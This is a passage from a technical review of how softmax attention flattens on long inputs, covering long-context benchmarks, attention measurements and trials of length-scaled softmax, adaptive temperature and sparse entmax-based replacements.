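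*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) tested 26 models at eight lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. The average model's overall cumulative score was 24.3% lower over all lengths up to 1 million tokens than over all lengths up to 128,000. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell the least, by 8.5%, and that of GLM-4.7 without reasoning fell the most, by 60.5%.

| Test | Model | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
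|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, retrieval | GPT-5.2 | 88 (8K to 128K) | 47 (8K to 1M) |
| ATLAS, question answering | GPT-5.2 | 75 (8K to 128K) | 31 (8K to 1M) |
| ATLAS, retrieval | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85 (8K to 128K) | 50 (8K to 1M) |
| GraphNIAH | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71 (200K) | 60 (922K) |
| LongBench | Jev | 93.5 (4K to 8K) | 74.5 (about 20K) |

The cumulative scores understate the fall because the score for 8,000 to 1 million tokens includes the good results on short inputs. Without those results, GPT-5.2's average retrieval score between 128,000 and 1 million tokens is about 42. However, the test cut out the middle of any input that was longer than a model could accept, so some models may have failed because the answer was missing rather than because of attention.

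The decline also depended strongly on the task. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 98 on in-context learning over the full range of lengths, while their retrieval scores fell by more than 40%. Flattening could produce this difference if retrieval depends on one passage and in-context learning draws on many examples, but the tasks differ in many other ways.

*GraphNIAH* (2026), which tests reasoning over real-world graphs hidden in long texts, found much milder effects. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 64% and then 60%. Neither model's change was statistically significant. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens and made them harder. Models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several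 basic versions, but their scores fell sharply as the difficulty rose.

Accuracy can start to fall at very short lengths. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among set options instead of writing text. All three lost accuracy as inputs grew from about 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. They also used evidence least well when it was near the middle of the input. Flattening alone can't explain this, because the sum of exponentials in softmax doesn't depend on a token's position. In the LongBench comparison, the longer inputs are also different questions, which may be harder for other reasons.

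### Attention on the evidence

None of these benchmarks measures attention. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, recorded attention and errors in 126,473 trials on five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", surrounded by filler, and ended by asking for the code. All inputs fitted within the models' context windows.

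Qwen2.5-1.5B kept an accuracy of 96% to 100% at up to 32,768 tokens when the filler was neutral, such as random words or a repeated sentence. When the filler was made of statements in the same form as the evidence, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens. The number of tokens was the same in both cases, so length alone can't explain the drop. The result fits the softmax formula, in which thousands of low-scoring tokens can receive less total weight than a few tokens with scores close to the highest score.

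Liu measured attention in the eight heads of each model that attended most to the evidence in a short prompt. With competing filler, the share of these heads' attention on the evidence fell from 0.51–0.77 to 0.17–0.31. The logarithm of that share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' loss, which measures how much less probable the correct answer became. The logarithm of the input length explained only 2% to 8%.

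Length varied only from 512 to 2,048 tokens in this comparison, which left little room for it to explain more. But the result was similar in Qwen2.5-1.5B from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens, where attention explained 32% and length 2%. This model's loss stayed near zero until the weight on the evidence dropped to about 0.35, then rose steeply. A head can apparently lose about half of its normal weight on the evidence before the answer gets worse.

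A weakness in the design makes these results hard to interpret. Liu drew the competing statements from 51 nouns, so some gave a different code for the noun in the original statement. These conflicts caused nearly all the loss in accuracy. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% without a conflict and 25% to 52% with at least one. If a prompt gives two codes for the river in identical wording, nothing marks the original as correct, so even a perfect reader could only guess.

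Guessing evenly between two codes gives a loss of 0.69, and guessing evenly among four gives 1.39. Qwen2.5-1.5B's losses were higher, at 1.37 with one conflict and 2.48 with three, but a model that confidently picks one of the codes at random would also do worse than guessing evenly. Much of the decline may therefore reflect ambiguous questions. In prompts without a conflict, where the question had a clear answer, attention on the evidence explained only 2% to 10% of the variation in the small losses.

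### Cause and effect

In Liu's experiment, a conflicting statement draws attention away from the evidence and also supplies a plausible wrong answer, so the low weight on the evidence may not cause the error. Liu recorded attention and loss in the same run without changing the weights, and describes the findings as predictive, not causal.

Attention weights also show only part of how information moves through the model. By the middle layers, a token's vector contains information from the tokens around it, so a head may get the evidence from a neighbouring token. A head can also attend to the right tokens while a later layer uses the retrieved information incorrectly.

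Changing what the model attends to is more informative. Xu and colleagues used entropy to decide which parts of the attention matrix to compute while a model reads its prompt, and skipped the rest. The average score on LongBench fell slightly, from 48.94 to 48.91 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 48.82 to 47.98 for Qwen2.5-7B. If the many small weights on irrelevant tokens had been a major source of errors in these tests, dropping much of the matrix should have raised the scores. But the method may also have dropped useful tokens, which would hide a benefit.

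In another experiment, Liu hid the filler from attention but left the evidence at its original distance from the question. Hidden tokens get no weight, so they can't flatten the attention distribution. Even so, accuracy in Qwen2.5-1.5B was 48% to 54% at 32,768 tokens, compared with 96% to 99% when the same filler was visible. Liu attributes the loss to the long gap between visible positions, which doesn't occur in training.

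Putting 30,000 hidden filler tokens between each question and its answer options also lowered the scores of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by 11 to 18 points. These failures occurred at lengths the models accept, and added competition within the softmax can't have caused them.

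## Trials of scores rescaled with sequence length

If flattening causes a model's errors on long inputs, sharper attention should remove them. Researchers usually sharpen attention by multiplying every score by a number that grows with sequence length, which lowers the temperature as the input gets longer. The clearest trial changes only this multiplier in a trained model. Most trials also retrain the model or change its position encoding, so an improvement may have several causes.

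### Scores multiplied by log n

Chiang and Cholak proposed multiplying the scores by ln n after trying to train transformers on two simple tasks, computing parity and deciding whether a string begins with a 1. They built a transformer by hand that computes parity at every length, but training never found such a solution. When they varied only the parameter in the hand-built model that computes the share of ones in the string, the loss rose and fell so rapidly around the correct value of 1 that gradient descent would be unlikely to settle there. Sharper attention doesn't address this problem, and they offered the multiplier only for the second task.

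Transformers learn that task easily but generalise badly to longer strings. Chiang and Cholak trained them on strings of up to 10, 30, 100 or 300 symbols and tested them on strings of 1,000. All four groups made errors, and the models trained on the shortest strings did little better than guessing. Models trained on shorter strings gave the first symbol less attention at test time.

They explain this with a one-layer model in which every symbol votes for its own value and the first symbol's score leads the rest by c. The first symbol has e^c votes and every other symbol has one, so in a string of n symbols the first is certain to win only if c is larger than about ln n. Training on strings of 10 symbols requires a c of only about 2.3, which gives the first symbol 10 votes. In a random string of 1,000 symbols, those 10 votes give the right answer only about 62% of the time.

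Multiplying the scores by ln n changes the first symbol's weight before normalization from e^c to n^c. With c = 1, that weight is n, which exceeds the other symbols' combined weight of n − 1 at every length. Models trained with this multiplier at each of the four training lengths classified the strings of 1,000 symbols perfectly.

The gain in machine translation was much smaller. Chiang and Cholak trained English-to-Vietnamese models and measured BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with reference translations. The multiplier made almost no difference when training and test sentences had the same lengths (32.5 with it, 32.6 without). When they trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, it raised the score from 11.4 to 12.4. That gain is statistically significant, but its small size suggests that flattening contributed little to the low scores on longer sentences. The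 models trained on short sentences had only a third as much text and faced a harder test set, so length doesn't explain the whole gap between 11.4 and 32.6. Long sentences also have positions and structures that short ones lack.

### A learned multiplier in each head

Nakanishi (2025) proposed Scalable-Softmax (SSMax) in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*. SSMax multiplies the scores by s·ln n, where n is the sequence length and each head learns its own s, so a token with score z gets a weight proportional to n^(sz).

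Each head therefore has a threshold of 1/s. If the top score leads the next one by more than 1/s, its weight approaches 1 as the input gets longer. If all the scores lie within 1/s of each other, the top weight still approaches 0, so a head can average over many tokens by keeping their scores close together. With s = 0.43, the threshold is about 2.3, and a token that leads by 5 has a weight of 0.9997 among 1,024 tokens, compared with 0.13 under plain softmax.

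Nakanishi chose ln n after training a 162-million-parameter model that learned a separate multiplier for every length from 1 to 1,024 tokens. The learned multipliers followed a curve of the form a·ln n + b.

In the main experiment, Nakanishi trained models of the same size on sequences of 1,024 tokens. SSMax lowered the training loss by about 0.008. Nakanishi then tested the models on texts of up to 20,000 tokens and, after some training on question answering, on finding a seven-digit number hidden in a long text. The model with SSMax could find the number in texts about ten times as long as its training sequences.

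| Attention rule | Loss on longer text | Finding the hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Rises sharply | Fails beyond short texts |
| SSMax | Stays low up to about 10 times the training length | Mostly succeeds up to about 10 times the training length |
| SSMax with s fixed at 1 | Similar to SSMax | Noticeably worse than SSMax |
| SSMax with a learned constant added to s·ln n | Between softmax and SSMax | Better than softmax, well below SSMax |
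| Softmax in training, SSMax afterwards | Worse than SSMax on short texts | Much better than softmax, well below SSMax |
| Softmax for 175,000 training steps, SSMax for the last 25,000 | Close to SSMax | Slightly better than switching after training |

The model with a constant added to its multiplier had the lowest training loss but lost much of the benefit of rescaling on long texts. The constant doesn't grow with length, so the model can fit its training lengths well while the length-dependent part of the multiplier stays too small. Good performance at the training length is therefore a poor guide to which rule will work on longer texts.

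Nakanishi also recorded how much attention the heads gave to the hidden number in texts of 8,000 tokens. In the softmax model, even the head that attended to it most gave it almost no weight. Some heads in the SSMax model concentrated on it. In 100 trials per model, higher weight on the number was associated with correct answers.

#### The change to the position encoding

Every test of longer texts also changed RoPE. Nakanishi raised its base, θ, from 10,000 to 500,000 without further training. This slows most of the rotations, so distant tokens produce angles closer to those in training, but it also changes the angles between nearby tokens. The softmax model got worse even at lengths it had trained on, so part of its failure comes from the new rotations. The SSMax models tolerated the change better, perhaps because their sharper attention was less sensitive to small errors in the scores,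 but that is a different advantage from withstanding extra tokens.

Switching a softmax-trained model to SSMax is the best test of flattening here, because both versions use the same rotations and their parameters come from the same softmax training run. Nakanishi set s to 0.168 so that the multiplier s·ln n would average about 1 over the training lengths. It is 0.47 at 16 tokens, 1.16 at 1,024 and 1.51 at 8,000. The switch sharpens attention above about 380 tokens and flattens it below that, which would explain the higher loss on short texts. Retrieval from long texts improved substantially, so flattening accounts for part of the softmax model's failure. The separate question-answering training before the retrieval test slightly weakens this comparison.

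*Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) proposes a new position encoding and compares it with others, each with and without SSMax. SSMax improved performance on longer inputs for almost all the encodings, and the new encoding beat the others in both conditions. A better multiplier and a better position encoding therefore fix partly separate problems, as the experiments on unseen positions would suggest.

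### How fast the multiplier should grow

Developers of large language models also rescale scores with length. Besides Qwen's log n rule and YaRN's (log n)² rule, Chen and colleagues list SWAN-GPT as using a log n factor, and *Scale-invariant Attention* lists Meta's Llama 4 as another model that does. Theory doesn't determine which rule to use, because the critical rate depends on how the scores are distributed.

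To measure the multiplier that a trained model needs at longer lengths, Wang and colleagues multiplied the attention scores of their language model without position encoding, trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, by different factors. The table compares the factors that worked with the values given by two growth laws, both set to 1 at the training length.

| Length | Multiplier the model needed | Growth like log n | Growth like (log n)² |
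|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | about 1.2 | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| 8,192 | about 1.5 | 1.18 | 1.40 |
| 16,384 | about 1.8 | 1.27 | 1.62 |

The model needed even more sharpening than (log n)² provides. If the relevant token's score led those of equal competitors by 5, multipliers of 1.14, 1.28 and 1.42 would keep its weight constant as tokens were added. The model needed larger multipliers, which suggests that the relevant tokens had a smaller lead or that the added text contained stronger competitors.

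This model had no explicit position encoding for longer inputs to disturb, and its parameters stayed the same, so the experiment comes close to isolating the effect of flattening. YaRN is a weaker test because it changes RoPE's rotations as well as the scores. When it restored retrieval in a model that had failed at twice its training length, the slower rotations could have caused most of the improvement. Developers have used a rescaling rule more widely, but that doesn't separate these causes either, since they also train their models on long texts.

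A single multiplier for the whole network may be wrong for many heads. Wang and colleagues found that heads behaved differently as inputs grew longer. Based on a measure of how many tokens a head effectively uses, *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that heads with different tasks need different scaling schedules. A head that retrieves one fact should attend more sharply as the number of competing tokens grows, but a head that averages over a passage may need no change.

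### Multipliers that depend on the query or the distance

*Selective Attention* (2024) rescales attention scores according to content instead of length. A learned function computes a multiplier for each token from the token's own vector, so some queries can produce sharp weights and others broad ones. The formula doesn't include input length, so a query vector that stays the same on a longer input gets the same multiplier, and its weights still flatten as tokens are added. The method gives a head more control over its sharpness, but the condition behind the flattening proofs still holds unless the multiplier can grow without limit.

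*Scale-invariant Attention* adjusts each attention score according to the token's distance, because log n scaling treats a token ten places back the same as one 10,000 places back. In simulations with Gaussian scores and in trained models, log n scaling kept entropy low on long inputs, but the share of attention on the latest 100 tokens still fell quickly as the input grew.

The proposed method replaces the score z of a token t places back with aₜ·z + mₜ, where

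aₜ = √(2 ln(t/τ + 1) + 1)

mₜ = −2 ln(t/τ + 1)

and τ sets the distance below which scores barely change. A value of 10 tokens worked best of the five tested. For a token 10,000 places back, the multiplier is 3.85 and the penalty is 13.8. A score of 0 becomes −13.8, while a score of 4 becomes 1.6. A distant token can therefore still attract attention, but only if its original score is exceptional.

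If the original scores are independent and standard normal, the expected exponential of the adjusted score is proportional to 1/(t/τ + 1). Each tenfold range of distances then gets about the same total attention, so tokens 100 to 1,000 places back together receive about as much as those 1,000 to 10,000 places back. This is the borderline case in Lian's analysis of distance penalties, where the share of attention on recent tokens still shrinks as the input gets longer, but very slowly.

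With this method, a model with 162 million parameters predicted text better on inputs at least 16 times as long as those in training, but it only matched the best alternatives at retrieving a hidden item. Predicting ordinary text depends heavily on nearby words, so protecting attention to them may improve prediction without making a distant fact easier to find. This suggests that flattening can harm a model by taking weight away from recent text, even when a sharper head could still find its target.

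### Temperature chosen from entropy

The methods with a log n factor raise the multiplier on every long input, whether the weights are already sharp or not. Adaptive temperature, from Veličković and colleagues, responds to the weights themselves. It applies softmax once, measures the entropy H of the result, and then applies softmax again at the temperature

θ ≈ 1 / (−1.791 + 4.917H − 2.3H² + 0.481H³ − 0.037H⁴)

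with a ceiling of 1 so that it never flattens the weights. An entropy of 1 gives a temperature of 0.79, and an entropy of 4 gives 0.42, which multiplies the scores by about 2.4.

To fit the formula, Veličković and colleagues collected cases from the maximum-finding model in which the largest item did not have the highest score. For each case, they searched for the temperature that gave the largest item the most weight, then fitted a curve to the results. They applied the formula to the trained models without changing any parameters.

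| Items | Accuracy with softmax | Accuracy with adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

Accuracy at 1,024 items rose by 3.9 points, the largest gain at any size, but 42% of the answers were still wrong. The gains are statistically significant at every size from 64 items up, so sharpening helps, though most of the failure remains.

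Part of the shortfall may come from the formula. With the published coefficients, the expression in brackets falls below 1 again at an entropy of about 6, equal to that of roughly 400 equally weighted items, and soon turns negative. Above this entropy the rule can no longer sharpen attention, although the weights are flattest there. The exact threshold is uncertain because the coefficients are rounded, but weights over 4,096 items can have an entropy of up to 8.3, well above it.

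The other part of the failure comes from ranking items in the wrong order, which no temperature can fix. In Mohsenvand's replication, the right item had the highest score in only about a third of the sets of 4,096 items, so sharpening can't raise accuracy much above that. Adaptive temperature gained 2.3 points, far less than the 19 points that zero temperature recovered in the replication, though the two models' baselines differ.

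#### Why sharpening cannot repair a wrong ranking

Multiplying all of a query's scores by the same positive number does not change their order. Suppose the right token scores 5.0, one wrong token scores 5.2, and 100 other tokens score 2.0 each. The table shows how softmax divides the attention weight among them as the temperature falls.

| Temperature | Right token | Wrong token with the highest score | Other 100 tokens together |
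|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.73 | below 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.88 | below 0.001 |

Moderate sharpening nearly triples the right token's weight by suppressing the many low-scoring tokens. Further sharpening moves weight from the right token to the one that scores higher. The right token never gets more weight than that token at any temperature, and the best temperature depends on the gap between their scores.

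Veličković and colleagues use this danger to argue against a temperature of zero. They argue that a model needs large parameters to produce sharp weights, and that large parameters make overfitting and wrong rankings more likely. Their moderate rule makes sense if later layers can still use the right token when it holds a third of the weight. In the maximum-finding task, however, zero temperature beat ordinary softmax on large sets despite the wrong rankings, because ordinary softmax spread so much of the weight over the many other items.

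Adjustments that treat tokens or vector components differently can change the order of tokens by attention score. The distance penalty in *Scale-invariant Attention*, for example, can move a nearby token ahead of a distant one. Whether that helps depends on the task. A head looking for the largest number in a list should ignore distance.

#### Algorithms written as text

Veličković and colleagues also tested adaptive temperature on CLRS-Text, a benchmark of 30 algorithms whose inputs and steps appear as text. Adding the formula to a trained Gemma 2B didn't work well, so they fine-tuned two copies of the model on the benchmark, one with ordinary softmax and one with adaptive temperature in every head. They tested both on problem sizes inside and outside the training range.

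The copy with adaptive temperature did better on nearly all 30 algorithms. The exceptions included heapsort, bubble sort and Kruskal's algorithm for spanning trees. These produce long texts, and Veličković and colleagues suspect that the data used to fit the formula didn't cover the conditions that arise there.

The improvement after fine-tuning may not come from sharper weights on the longer problems, because a model that trains with the new rule can also learn different queries and keys, including ones that rank tokens better. The failure without fine-tuning is only weak evidence against flattening as the cause, since the formula is designed to focus attention on a single token and numbers in text often span several.

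### Tables with more rows than in training

Tables offer a cleaner test than text because the order of their rows doesn't matter. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) introduces a transformer with about 28 million parameters that predicts missing values in a table column. It uses the labelled rows as examples and needs no further training. In its last stage, each row is one token and has no position encoding, so adding rows makes more tokens compete for attention without creating unseen positions.

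Query-aware scalable softmax (QASSMax) is a variant of SSMax. A small network takes ln n as input and produces a separate multiplier for each component of the query in each head. A second network takes the query as input and adjusts each multiplier by a factor between 0 and 2. Because the components can be scaled by different amounts, QASSMax can change the ranking of the tokens as well as the sharpness of their weights.

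To test it, Qu and colleagues built a dataset with four clusters of points from one class and one "anchor" point from the other. Each model had to classify the 20 test points closest to the anchor. They then added points to the four clusters, up to about 15,000. The models had trained on tables of 1,024 rows, at most about 920 of them labelled, so the largest test had at least 16 times as many labelled examples as any training table.

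| Attention rule | As the clusters grew |
|---|---|
| Softmax without length scaling | Accuracy fell and entropy rose |
| SSMax | Better than softmax, but accuracy fell substantially at the largest sizes |
| QASSMax | 100% accuracy and low entropy up to 15,000 points |

Qu and colleagues divided the entropy by ln n, so its rise without scaling wasn't just an effect of the extra rows. The three models were trained separately, and the task is extreme, with only one useful row. This is still strong evidence that flattening is a cause, because the usual rival explanation, unseen positions, doesn't apply. The difference between SSMax and QASSMax suggests that one number per head isn't always enough.

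The results on real tables are more mixed. In a comparison on 60 datasets, QASSMax improved the model by about 100 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 64% of head-to-head comparisons. A better optimiser helped about as much. But these datasets had at most 2,048 labelled rows, only about twice as many as in training, so the gain is weak evidence about much longer inputs.

Length scaling didn't replace training on larger tables. Qu and colleagues trained the final model, with QASSMax, in three stages and compared its average rank (lower is better) with those of other methods after each stage.

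| Training so far | Average rank, all datasets | Average rank, datasets with more than 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Tables of 1,024 rows | 9.94 | 14.91 |
| Then tables of up to 10,240 rows | 5.69 | 5.50 |
| Then tables of up to 60,000 rows | 5.41 | 4.71 |

After the first stage of 500,000 steps, the model ranked about level on large datasets with XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees (average rank 14.60). A second stage of only 40,000 steps moved it far ahead. Some of this improvement came from extra training in general, since the average over all datasets improved too. The larger improvement on large datasets indicates that an attention head needs to learn what to look for among thousands of rows, even when its scores grow with length.

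### A replication at 1 to 3 billion parameters

Most of these trials come from the people who proposed the methods. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 transformer configurations, including SSMax, under a single training recipe. Each model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on about 23 billion tokens in sequences of 1,024. The main measure was average accuracy on 12 benchmarks, with tasks such as answering questions about everyday physics and predicting the last word of a passage.

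SSMax was the second worst of the 20. Its average accuracy was 42.1%, compared with 48.3% for plain softmax, and its loss on unseen text was 3% higher. Three softmax runs with different random seeds differed by only about 0.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 6.2-point drop. A version with 3 billion parameters failed to train. Its gradients grew from 27 to 1,578 over about 1,600 steps, and the run then broke down numerically.

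These tests could hardly have shown the benefit SSMax is meant to provide, because the study reports none on inputs longer than the training length of 1,024 tokens. Within that length, training has already adjusted the softmax scores to the number of competing tokens, so SSMax has little extra flattening to correct. Nakanishi found the large differences beyond 1,024 tokens. The replication is therefore evidence about the drawbacks of SSMax on ordinary inputs, not about its effect on longer ones.

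This result contradicts the claim that SSMax lowers the loss at the training length, and the implementation may explain why. Zhao and colleagues started s at 1.19, which multiplies the scores by about 8.3 at 1,024 tokens, giving a temperature of 0.12. They regard this as matching the usual scaling because 0.12 is close to 1/√d, which is 0.125 in their model, but ordinary attention multiplies the dot products by 1/√d, so the matching temperature would be √d, or 8. The SSMax scores therefore started at least 8 times as large as in the baseline, and because s was kept above 0.5, the multiplier at 1,024 tokens could never fall below about 3.5.

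Such large scores could leave many heads with almost all their weight on one token and very small gradients early in training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Nakanishi's version with s fixed at 1 multiplies the scores by 6.9 at the same length and still reached a lower loss than softmax. However, that model was smaller and trained on about 18 times as many tokens, so it had more chance to adapt.

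The published results also disagree. Zhao and colleagues describe drops of 1.4 to 2.5 points on nearly every benchmark and no large drop on any. Drops of that size can't average 6.2 points, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. They attribute the drops to SSMax making attention less able to concentrate, but this is hard to reconcile with a rule that multiplied the scores by 3.5 or more at 1,024 tokens.

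The failure at 3 billion parameters comes from one run, and Zhao and colleagues didn't tune the recipe for any method. They note that different settings might make the model stable. A developer who wanted sharper attention on long inputs would still have to consider the risk of instability, because a multiplier present throughout training affects every head at every length.

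## Trials of replacements for softmax

Scaling the scores with length sharpens softmax but still gives every token some weight. Other trials replace softmax itself. Sparse functions give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, which can stop the weights from flattening as inputs get longer. *SSA* proposes Scaled Signed Averaging, which replaces the exponential with a power so that weight concentrates more slowly as scores grow. Each kind of replacement tends to worsen the problem that the other addresses. Sparse functions move all the weight to one token sooner than softmax does, and a power separates high scores from low ones less sharply, so its weights flatten sooner.

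### Functions that can give a token no weight

The α-entmax family gives a token with score z the weight

max(0, (α − 1)z − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

where α is a number above 1 and τ is a threshold that makes the weights of one query sum to 1. A token gets no weight if (α − 1)z is at or below τ. As α approaches 1, the function approaches softmax, and α = 2 gives sparsemax. Higher values of α produce more zeros.

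Suppose two relevant tokens score 2 and 1.6, and every other token scores 0. With α = 1.5, the scores are halved and the threshold is 0.2, so the relevant tokens get weights of (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36. The others fall below the threshold and get zero weight, however many there are.

| Irrelevant tokens | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 and 0.37 | 0.64 and 0.36 | 0.70 and 0.30 |
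| 100 | 0.07 and 0.04 | 0.64 and 0.36 | 0.70 and 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 and 0.0005 | 0.64 and 0.36 | 0.70 and 0.30 |

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* proves that under α-entmax, k tokens with equal scores share all the weight if they lead the rest by at least k^(1 − α)/(α − 1). With α = 1.5, one token needs a lead of only 2, and a group of four needs a lead of 1. Under softmax, one token needs a lead of 13.8 to hold even half the weight against a million equal competitors. With α = 1.5, a single token that leads equal competitors by only 1 still keeps at least a quarter of the weight at every length.

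With sparsemax, one extra token can change the output of a very long input. Suppose the last token in a long list has a score of 0.5 and all the others have a score of 0. Sparsemax gives the last token about half the weight. If a second copy of that token is added, the two copies take all the weight, so the output changes noticeably however long the list is. Under softmax, the outputs for the two lists become indistinguishable as the lists grow.

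The guarantees fail when added tokens have scores closer and closer to the highest one, as in maximum-finding. If the scores are evenly spaced below the highest, the formula implies that the number of tokens with nonzero weight grows like n^(1/α), which is n^(2/3) for 1.5-entmax and √n for sparsemax. Under softmax, the number of tokens that share most of the weight grows like n.

### A learned temperature for sparse attention

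Entmax can also ignore too much. The spread of random scores grows with their number, so at a fixed temperature more and more tokens fall below the threshold as the input gets longer. Adaptive-Scalable Entmax (ASEntmax) corrects for this by multiplying the scores by

δ + β(ln n)^γ

before it applies α-entmax. Each head computes β and γ from the query's vector, so different queries can have different multipliers. A positive γ sharpens attention on longer inputs, and a negative γ spreads it out.

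On the maximum-finding task, the researchers' own softmax model, trained on up to 16 items, was right 24.1% of the time when tested on 4,096. Accuracy rose to 36.8% with 1.5-entmax, 44.6% with sparsemax and 53.4% with α = 16, the order expected from n^(1/α). It fell to 28.1% with α = 64, probably because such sharp weights leave too little gradient for training. ASEntmax reached 62.7% with γ fixed at 3, but only 45.9% with γ = 4. In Mohsenvand's softmax-trained networks, reading only the top-scoring item gave 36.3% at this size, so sharper weights alone are unlikely to explain the 62.7%. Training with a sparse function may also teach a network to rank the items better.

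#### Retrieval, copying, reversing and sorting

The researchers also trained small transformers, with 2 to 10 million parameters, on sequences of 32 to 64 tokens. In the retrieval task, the input lists keys with their values and ends with four keys, whose values the model must write. Each cell below gives the percentage of test cases in which the whole output was correct. The entmax models used α = 1.5.

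| Task | Length, relative to training | Softmax | SSMax | Entmax, fixed temperature | ASEntmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 256 times | 80.2 | 90.6 | 66.8 | 99.0 |
| Retrieval | 1,024 times | 3.0 | 26.7 | 9.3 | 95.3 |
| Reversal | 4 times | 0 | 0 | 28.5 | 96.4 |
| Reversal | 8 times | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 56.7 |
| Copying | 16 times | 99.4 | 99.6 | 0.2 | 99.4 |
| Copying | 64 times | 85.5 | 95.8 | 0 | 86.6 |
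| Sorting | 4 times | 0 | 0 | 57.8 | 79.7 |
| Sorting | 8 times | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In their discussion, the researchers report 96.4% for ASEntmax on retrieval at 256 times the training length, but both of their tables give 99.0%. The 96.4% is probably a mistake, because it matches the reversal result.

The best evidence that exact zeros help comes from comparing ASEntmax with a softmax model that has the same learned multiplier, so that the two differ only in the function that turns attention scores into weights. On retrieval at 1,024 times the training length, ASEntmax scored 95.3% and the softmax model scored 21.7%. On reversal at four times the training length, ASEntmax scored 96.4% and the softmax model scored 0%.

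Setting some attention weights to zero without an adjustable temperature hurt accuracy on copying, where a model needs every token in the input. All the ASEntmax heads learned a negative γ on this task, which spreads attention out on longer inputs. Fixed-temperature entmax has the same four scores in the same order for copying and reversal, so one set may be a transcription error. The failure on copying is probably real, because entmax also fell to 0.1% at 16 times the training length with a different position encoding, while softmax scored 98.3%.

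Position encoding mattered as much as the attention function. All the models above used a mixed encoding, in which half the heads had no position encoding and half had ALiBi's distance penalty. With RoPE, no function scored above 5% on retrieval at only four times the training length. At that length, softmax sorted 46.6% of lists correctly with no position encoding and none with the mixed encoding.

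Exact zeros turn a distance penalty into a hard limit on how far back a head can attend. If α is 1.5, the scores span a range of 5.69 before the penalty, and the penalty is 0.1 per position, no token more than 77 positions back can get any weight. The mix of heads also compensates for this, because the heads without a penalty can still reach distant tokens.

These scores reflect what the methods can achieve more than what they reliably achieve. Each is the best score from runs with three random seeds and various learning rates, and the researchers usually chose the checkpoint that did best at eight times the training length.

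#### Language models

The same researchers trained language models with 420 million parameters on 7 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048. All four functions did about equally well on short tests. The table gives perplexity on scientific papers (lower is better) and the percentage of correct answers on two tests of finding an item hidden in a long text.

| Function | Perplexity, 2,048 tokens | Perplexity, 16,384 tokens | Easier retrieval, 16,384 tokens | Harder retrieval, 4,096 tokens |
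|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 17.10 | 12.71 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| SSMax | 17.02 | 12.31 | 75.2 | 64.4 |
| Entmax, fixed temperature | 16.85 | 10.07 | 1.2 | 64.8 |
| ASEntmax | 16.86 | 10.01 | 97.4 | 83.2 |

Giving some tokens exactly zero weight accounted for nearly all the gain in perplexity, while scaling the temperature with length mattered more for the easier retrieval test. On that test, entmax with a fixed temperature did no better than softmax at 16,384 tokens. Entmax gives zero weight only to tokens that score below a threshold, and in a long text too many irrelevant tokens may score above it.

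Softmax's failure again depended partly on position encoding. After the researchers raised the encoding's base, without further training, a softmax model with RoPE answered 75.6% of the easier questions at 16,384 tokens. The change also raised the model's perplexity on a short-text test from 59.7 to 126.3.

### Softmax over a selected set of tokens

Entmax doesn't reduce the cost of attention much by itself, because a head has to compute every score before it can find the threshold. Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *DashAttention*, apply it to blocks of tokens instead. The method has three steps:

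1. It summarises each block of 64 tokens as one key vector, a weighted average of the block's keys.
2. It scores the query against these summaries and applies 1.5-entmax, which gives many blocks a weight of zero.
3. It applies softmax to the individual tokens in the remaining blocks, together with the nearest tokens.

Earlier methods of this kind keep the same number of blocks for every query. Huang and colleagues prove that softmax over a fixed number of tokens, k, does not flatten as the input grows, because its entropy can never exceed ln k. If a head keeps 4,096 tokens, a token whose score is 5 higher than each of the others gets 3.5% of the weight. That share is small, but it is the same whether the input has 10,000 tokens or 10 million.

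The proof holds whether or not the selection includes the right tokens. In the retrieval task above, models that applied softmax to the top 32 tokens lost the information even though their attention could not flatten any further. At 32 times the training length, they got less than 1% of cases right, while ordinary softmax got 98%.

Selection is harder when several query heads share one set of keys, as in many current models. These heads must also share one set of blocks, so the earlier methods average the heads' softmax weights and pick the k blocks with the highest averages. Huang and colleagues prove that these averages flatten as the number of blocks grows, and they argue that this makes the selection noisy. But the selection uses only the order of the averages, which can still be right when the averages are nearly equal. Flattening could therefore make selection worse, but the theorem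 doesn't show that it does. Averages of entmax weights don't flatten if the number of blocks with nonzero weight grows more slowly than the input.

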